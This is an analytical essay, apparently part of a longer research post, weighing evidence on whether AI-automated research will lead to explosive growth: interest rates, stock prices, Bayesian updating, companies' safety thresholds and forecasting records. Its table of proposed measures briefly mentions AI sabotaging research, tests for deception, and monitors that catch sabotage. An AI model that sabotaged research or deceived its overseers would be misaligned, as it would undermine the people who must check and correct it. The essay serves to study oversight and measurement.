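The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks a version of this measure that is harder to confuse with other trends. It traces a dollar spent on electronics through the whole supply chain to see how much goes to the owners of capital and how much to workers. If machines were starting to build machines without people, capital's share would approach 100%. In July 2026, that share was flat or slightly falling.

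### The interest rate argument

Statistics describe the recent past, but prices in financial markets depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise well before a singularity. People who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers then have to offer more to attract savings. In the simplest model,

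r = ρ + g/σ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how strongly people prefer the present to the future, g is the expected growth of consumption, and σ is how willing they are to shift consumption between years. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, growth of 1 percent gives a rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives a rate of 31 percent. A risk of extinction raises ρ. If investors saw a 5 percent chance of extinction every year, the rate would rise by about five points.

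Interest rates are an unusually convenient signal because expecting either a boom or a catastrophe would raise them. Rates also respond early. If investors were certain that growth would stay at 1 percent for ten years and then jump to 30 percent, the rate on a thirty-year bond would already be about 21 percent.

Chow and colleagues drew their evidence mainly from bonds whose payments rise with inflation, because the yields on these bonds show real rates directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Across 89 countries, higher professional growth forecasts also went with higher rates. All of this comes from ordinary changes in growth, and nobody has observed how bond markets behave before growth of 30 percent.

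Several objections concern what people would do with the money. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth isn't a single thing. Chow and colleagues themselves discuss a related problem. If AI brings new products, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, an extra dollar in the future may remain very valuable, and people will want to save. The same could be true of people who care mostly about being richer than their neighbours. Someone who expects AI to take their job also has a strong reason to save more.

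Uncertainty weakens the signal further. Savers care most about the future in which they stay poor, so a small chance of enormous wealth barely changes their behaviour. The same model shows how much this matters for the thirty-year bond:

| Chance that growth jumps to 30% after ten years | Thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 9.6% |
| 100% | 21.3% |

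An investor who gave a singularity a 10 percent chance would accept almost the same interest rate as one who thought it impossible. An increase of 0.4 percentage points could also have many other causes, including government borrowing.

In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They thought that either transformative AI was far away or markets were badly wrong. The table includes a third explanation, that investors took transformative AI seriously as a possibility but didn't expect it. Rates have since risen. The Stanford lab raised its grade for the ten-year rate from neutral in June 2026 to mild evidence in July, though it still described the rate as within its historical range. Investors as a group were not confident of explosive growth within ten years.

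### The fall in AI shares

Shares linked to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending, what returns it would bring, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

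It is tempting to conclude that investors stopped believing in rapid AI progress, but share prices are a much worse guide to that than interest rates. Faster growth raises future profits. It also raises interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today. If dividends grow as fast as the economy, the price of a share for each dollar of dividends is

1 / (r − g) = 1 / (ρ + g/σ − g)

When σ is 1, the two effects cancel, so expected growth doesn't affect the price. When σ is one half and ρ is 1 percent, raising expected growth from 1 to 5 percent lowers the price from 50 times the dividend to about 17 times. Fear of a catastrophe would also lower the price.

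The share prices of particular companies also depend on how much of the benefit those companies keep. AI could transform the economy while competition passed nearly all the benefits to customers, as happened with much of the early internet. Internet use kept growing after technology shares crashed in 2000.

The fall does show that investors had become less willing to pay for these companies' future profits. That could slow AI progress, since companies that can't raise money cheaply will build fewer data centres. A shortage of computing power would delay the research-first sequence more than a bad quarter for office software would.

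### What economists and forecasters expect

Most economists expect AI to raise growth without transforming it. In a 2023 survey that Chow and colleagues cite, 64 percent of the European economists who responded expected AI to raise world growth to between 4 and 6 percent over the following decade. Many of them added that the increase would probably be smaller. The other 36 percent expected no change. Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent is in the same range.

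Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, scarce land and energy, and people's preference for human services. They found none decisive and gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. They disagree with most economists more about what AI could do to the economy once it can replace workers in general than about how soon it will be able to. If an economist forecasts slow AI progress, we can therefore infer little about what they would expect from rapid progress.

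Forecasters' record on AI gives some reason to doubt cautious predictions. According to Todd's October article, skilled forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and they passed that by July. But someone could badly underestimate AI revenue and still be right about economic growth, because that revenue is less than half a percent of American output.

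## Judging from incomplete evidence which sequence is under way

By late 2026 AI was bringing in more money than forecasters had expected, while the overall economy grew at close to its usual pace. We would expect roughly that combination under three of the four views, so it does little to help us choose among them. An observation is informative only if it is much more likely under some views than others, and the order of events is often more informative than the events themselves.

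| Observation | Sudden-jump view | Economy-first view | Research-first view | Diffusion view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores rise much faster than productivity | Yes, until the jump | Only at first | Yes, until after research is automated | Yes, for decades |
| AI revenue reaches trillions of dollars a year | Not before the jump | Before the decisive systems | Not needed beforehand | Over decades |
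| Job losses spread far beyond software | Not before the jump | Years before the decisive systems | After research is automated | Gradually, over decades |
| Companies keep their best models to themselves | Yes, just before the jump | Not for long, because sales are worth too much | Yes, once the models can do research | No clear prediction |
| AI progress runs at several times its old pace | Very briefly, if at all | After many routine jobs have gone | Before most of the economy changes | Possible, with slow effects elsewhere |
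| An AI company no longer needs human researchers | At the jump, if at all | Late | Early | Gradually, if at all |
| One system is many years ahead of the trend | At the decisive moment | No | Not needed | No |
| World output doubles within four years | Not before the jump | Before the decisive systems | After superintelligence | Not in the coming decades |

The views differ most on whether research or the wider economy changes first. If world output doubled in four years while people still did most AI research, the economy-first view would be right and the others would be hard to defend. The economy-first view would be wrong if a company replaced all its researchers with AI while the economy grew at 3 percent.

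That second outcome would be consistent with both the research-first and diffusion views. On the research-first view, the automated researchers would soon produce AI that beats experts in nearly every field, whereas on the diffusion view, hospitals and law firms would look much the same five years later.

The sudden-jump and research-first views are hardest to tell apart, and the best clue is how long the middle stage lasts, when AI is moderately good at improving itself. Yudkowsky thought this stage might last a month, or even an hour. If AI is the main reason that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, as METR guesses, that stage has already lasted longer than he suggested.

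### An update with invented numbers

Bayes' rule combines such clues by multiplying the starting probability of each view by its likelihood, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if that view is right. Dividing each result by the total then makes the probabilities add up to 100 percent.

Suppose someone gives each view a 25 percent chance and then learns that AI research has sped up while world output has stayed on trend. The likelihoods are made up to show the method.

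| View | Start | Likelihood | Result | Result if the diffusion likelihood is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden-jump | 25% | 0.2 | 20% | 17% |
| Economy-first | 25% | 0.1 | 10% | 8% |
| Research-first | 25% | 0.6 | 60% | 50% |
| Diffusion | 25% | 0.1 | 10% | 25% |

For the research-first view, the calculation is

0.25 × 0.6 / (0.25 × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.1)) = 60%

A defender of the diffusion view would object that a likelihood of 0.1 is too low. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that AI methods might improve enormously faster, and they expect the economy to respond slowly, so the evidence shouldn't surprise them much. Raising the likelihood of the evidence under their view to 0.3 lowers the probability of the research-first view to 50 percent and raises that of the diffusion view from 10 to 25 percent. The odds between research-first and economy-first stay at six to one because the likelihoods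 under those two views haven't changed.

Two careful people who agree about every fact and every likelihood can still reach different conclusions if they start from different odds. Someone who begins with 70 percent on the diffusion view and 10 percent on each of the others, and who accepts the 0.3, ends with exactly 70 percent on diffusion. The evidence only shifts probability among the other three views, raising research-first to 20 percent.

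### Counting the same evidence twice

Repeating the update for each new piece of evidence is correct only if the pieces are independent. METR's assessment of Anthropic came out in early November. Lifland's group then moved its forecasts earlier, and Cotra calculated that researchers might be getting ten times as much done. Someone who treated these as three separate signs of faster research, using the original likelihoods each time, would multiply by 0.6 three times. The probability of the research-first view would rise from 25 to 96 percent.

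The forecasts and Cotra's calculation both start from METR's estimate, so once you know the estimate, they add almost no evidence that research has sped up, though they may help in working out the consequences. The correct likelihood for a later observation is its probability *given the earlier ones*, and a calculation based on the same number is about equally probable whichever view is right.

Most real cases are less clear. OpenAI found that its agents complete twice as many research tasks as they did in March. This result adds some evidence because it comes from a different company using a different method. But both companies test AI mostly on tasks whose results are easy to check. If such tests exaggerate how useful AI is, both results are wrong in the same direction.

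### How trends mislead

Many technologies follow an S-curve, in which growth looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. In the standard version, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the technology has reached. At 10 percent of the ceiling, it still grows at 90 percent of its original rate, and its level is only 10 percent below where unlimited exponential growth would have put it. Few measurements of AI are precise enough to detect a gap that small, and it doesn't become obvious until the technology is close to halfway to the ceiling. Automated research poses a similar problem, since an observer would need about a year to tell accelerating progress from steady progress.

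A slowdown is also easy to misread, because it may mean that one method is reaching its limits just before another takes over, as reasoning models did in 2024.

Steady improvement can also look like a sharp slowdown as benchmark scores approach 100 percent. Suppose a model's odds of solving a typical problem rise ninefold with each generation, from 1:1 to 9:1 to 81:1. Its score goes from 50 to 90 to 99 percent, a gain of 40 points and then only 9. METR's time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but it becomes imprecise when the tests run out of long tasks. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that range is more than six times the bottom.

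Another trap is choosing the date at which a trend bends after looking at the data. For Mythos Preview, moving that date back by one model cut the estimated speedup from more than fourfold to less than twofold. And if someone tests twenty possible dates, each with a 5 percent chance of showing a bend that isn't real, the chance of at least one false bend is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

In practice it is lower, because neighbouring dates share most of their data, but it is still far above 5 percent. The best check is whether the new trend predicts the results of models that nobody has measured yet.

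Finally, outsiders mostly measure released models. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's estimate of its own speedup rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 after METR included the latest internal models. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users can. If so, even a perfect test of a public model would miss much of what it can do inside the company.

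### Thresholds set in advance

One remedy is to decide beforehand what would count as an acceleration, so that nobody can later move the baseline to get a preferred answer. A good threshold specifies the measure, the baseline, the level that counts and what happens when AI reaches it. The three leading American AI companies all have thresholds for automated AI research in their safety policies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has the most detailed one. AI can meet it in two ways:

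- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five.
- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The earlier rate means both the rate Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest it had sustained over at least three generations of models. This protects against a baseline that happens to be slow. According to a footnote, doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, and doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold (9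 × 9).

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* rates AI "High" if it helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. Its "Critical" level requires either a superhuman research agent or the development of a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* also distinguishes acceleration from automation, but doesn't specify the size of the speedup as precisely as Anthropic or OpenAI does.

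| Company | Acceleration | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the earlier pace | Replaces all research scientists and engineers |
| OpenAI, "Critical" level | Five times the 2024 pace, for months | Research agent better than human scientists |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster than historical rates | Replaces any Google team that improves AI algorithms |

A company whose progress tripled would cross Anthropic's threshold, fall well short of OpenAI's "Critical" level and perhaps cross Google's. The same event could therefore produce three different announcements. OpenAI seems to recognise the problem. In September, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents.

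Companies can also change their own thresholds. Anthropic reworded its definition in April after readers found it unclear, and said the substance hadn't changed much. OpenAI began a larger revision in August. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's Astra model had come close to a critical threshold for hacking. The new rules may well be stricter, but a threshold is a weak commitment if the company can rewrite it when its models get close.

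FutureSearch found that the document released with Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google's research thresholds as not reached. The group estimated a roughly 30 percent chance that Google would report crossing one by late 2027.

### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold by July?

Anthropic's August risk report covered the models the company had on 15 July. It estimated the speedup from AI at less than twofold, a figure that Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) also reported. METR agreed in its review that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

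These two findings are compatible. The threshold is meant to prompt preparation before AI becomes dangerous, so a model can cross it and still pose little risk.

Anthropic's position changed within three months. In early November, according to Cotra, the company wrote in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. From METR's assessment, she concluded that Anthropic had already met it.

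Much of this disagreement was probably unavoidable, because the threshold of 2 lies in the middle of METR's range for the true speedup. The rest of the definition also requires Anthropic to judge what it "expects", what is "plausible" and whether further acceleration is likely, and Anthropic has commercial reasons to prefer one answer in a risk report and perhaps another in a sales pitch. A better rule might require Anthropic to act as soon as an outside reviewer puts the chance of a doubling above, for example, 25 percent. Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

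An earlier review shows why it helps to have outsiders check the evidence. When METR examined Anthropic's February report, it found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests.

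Crossing the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. The policy commits the company to pursue ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, and publish risk reports with outside review. It also recommends stronger protections for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone.

### What companies could measure

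Applying a threshold requires good data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed fourteen measures, some of which are now common, while others are still mostly or entirely internal to the companies.

| Measure | Public figures by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI's performance on research tasks | Common |
| Trials that compare AI, people and mixed teams | A few |
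| How often monitoring catches AI that is told to sabotage research | Little |
| Tests for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour | Common |
| Fall in the computing power needed for a given performance | Outside estimates, which vary widely |
| Staff views on productivity | Occasional surveys |
| AI's role in major decisions, such as starting a training run | Little |
| How researchers spend their time | Little |
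| Defects in AI's work, by how closely people reviewed it | Little |
| Attempts by AI to subvert real research | Some incidents, but no standard count |
| Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Outside estimates of staff numbers |
| How companies divide their computing power | Outside estimates and a few company figures |
| Computing's share of research spending | Outside estimates |
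| What AI may do without human approval | Little |

The measures that are easiest to find mostly cover what AI can do in tests, while the research-first view makes predictions about what AI does at work, where measures are missing. The closest is OpenAI's figure of three days of agent work for every day of human work, also reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026). But it doesn't show how the researchers' own days have changed. If they had moved from writing code to checking AI's code, that would be strong evidence of automation.

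None of the measures is reliable alone. Staff numbers should eventually fall as AI takes over, but they may rise first, because people become more valuable while they are the bottleneck. A drop in the computing needed for a given result shows greater efficiency, but the best achievable result may not be improving. Surveys miss tasks that researchers no longer think of as part of their job. Chan and his co-authors therefore recommend reading several measures together. For example, if AI made more of the major decisions while defects in its work were rising, the combination would be worrying even if neither trend was alarming alone.

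Companies could fairly easily collect figures on staff numbers, the division of computing power and computing's share of spending, so the obstacle is more often secrecy. The paper suggests that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps to be published as industry-wide totals. Totals would hide which company was ahead, but they would also hide an acceleration at a single company, which is where it would begin according to the research-first view.

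### How forecasters have done

Until better measurements exist, much depends on expert judgment. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that their six-month predictions usually came true in six to eighteen months.

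Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 97 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark in 2030, and it reached 94 percent more than three years before then. Most forecasters expected AI to handle three-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability in METR's tests by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

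Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated improvements at low scores. An improvement from 2 to 4 percent is about as large as one from 10 to 20 percent, because both roughly double the number of problems solved, but he had treated it more like one from 10 to 12.

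Some forecasts of AI progress were accurate, and others were too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. Forecasts for three other benchmarks were also close or fairly close, but AI did 20 points better than expected on Cybench, a hacking test. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project now estimates that the scenario's quantitative measures moved at about 75 percent of the predicted pace, up from its first estimate of 65. However, the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, predicting $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

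Forecasts about the wider economy were much more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by late 2026, and there was none. People therefore underestimated AI's abilities and revenue but not its effect on the economy, which is a mild reason to doubt the economy-first view. This is of little help in choosing among the other views, because under all of them abilities can advance much faster than output.

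The errors are a better guide to dates than to the order of events. Someone who expects automated research in 2032 because of forecasts made in 2025 should probably move the date earlier. It is hard to say how much earlier, because many of the errors had the same cause. Forecasters who doubted that the faster trend would last underestimated progress in mathematics, coding and time horizons, so these errors are closer to one mistake than three. Many forecasters have since corrected it. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after the end of 2025, so correcting forecasts like his again may make the dates too early.
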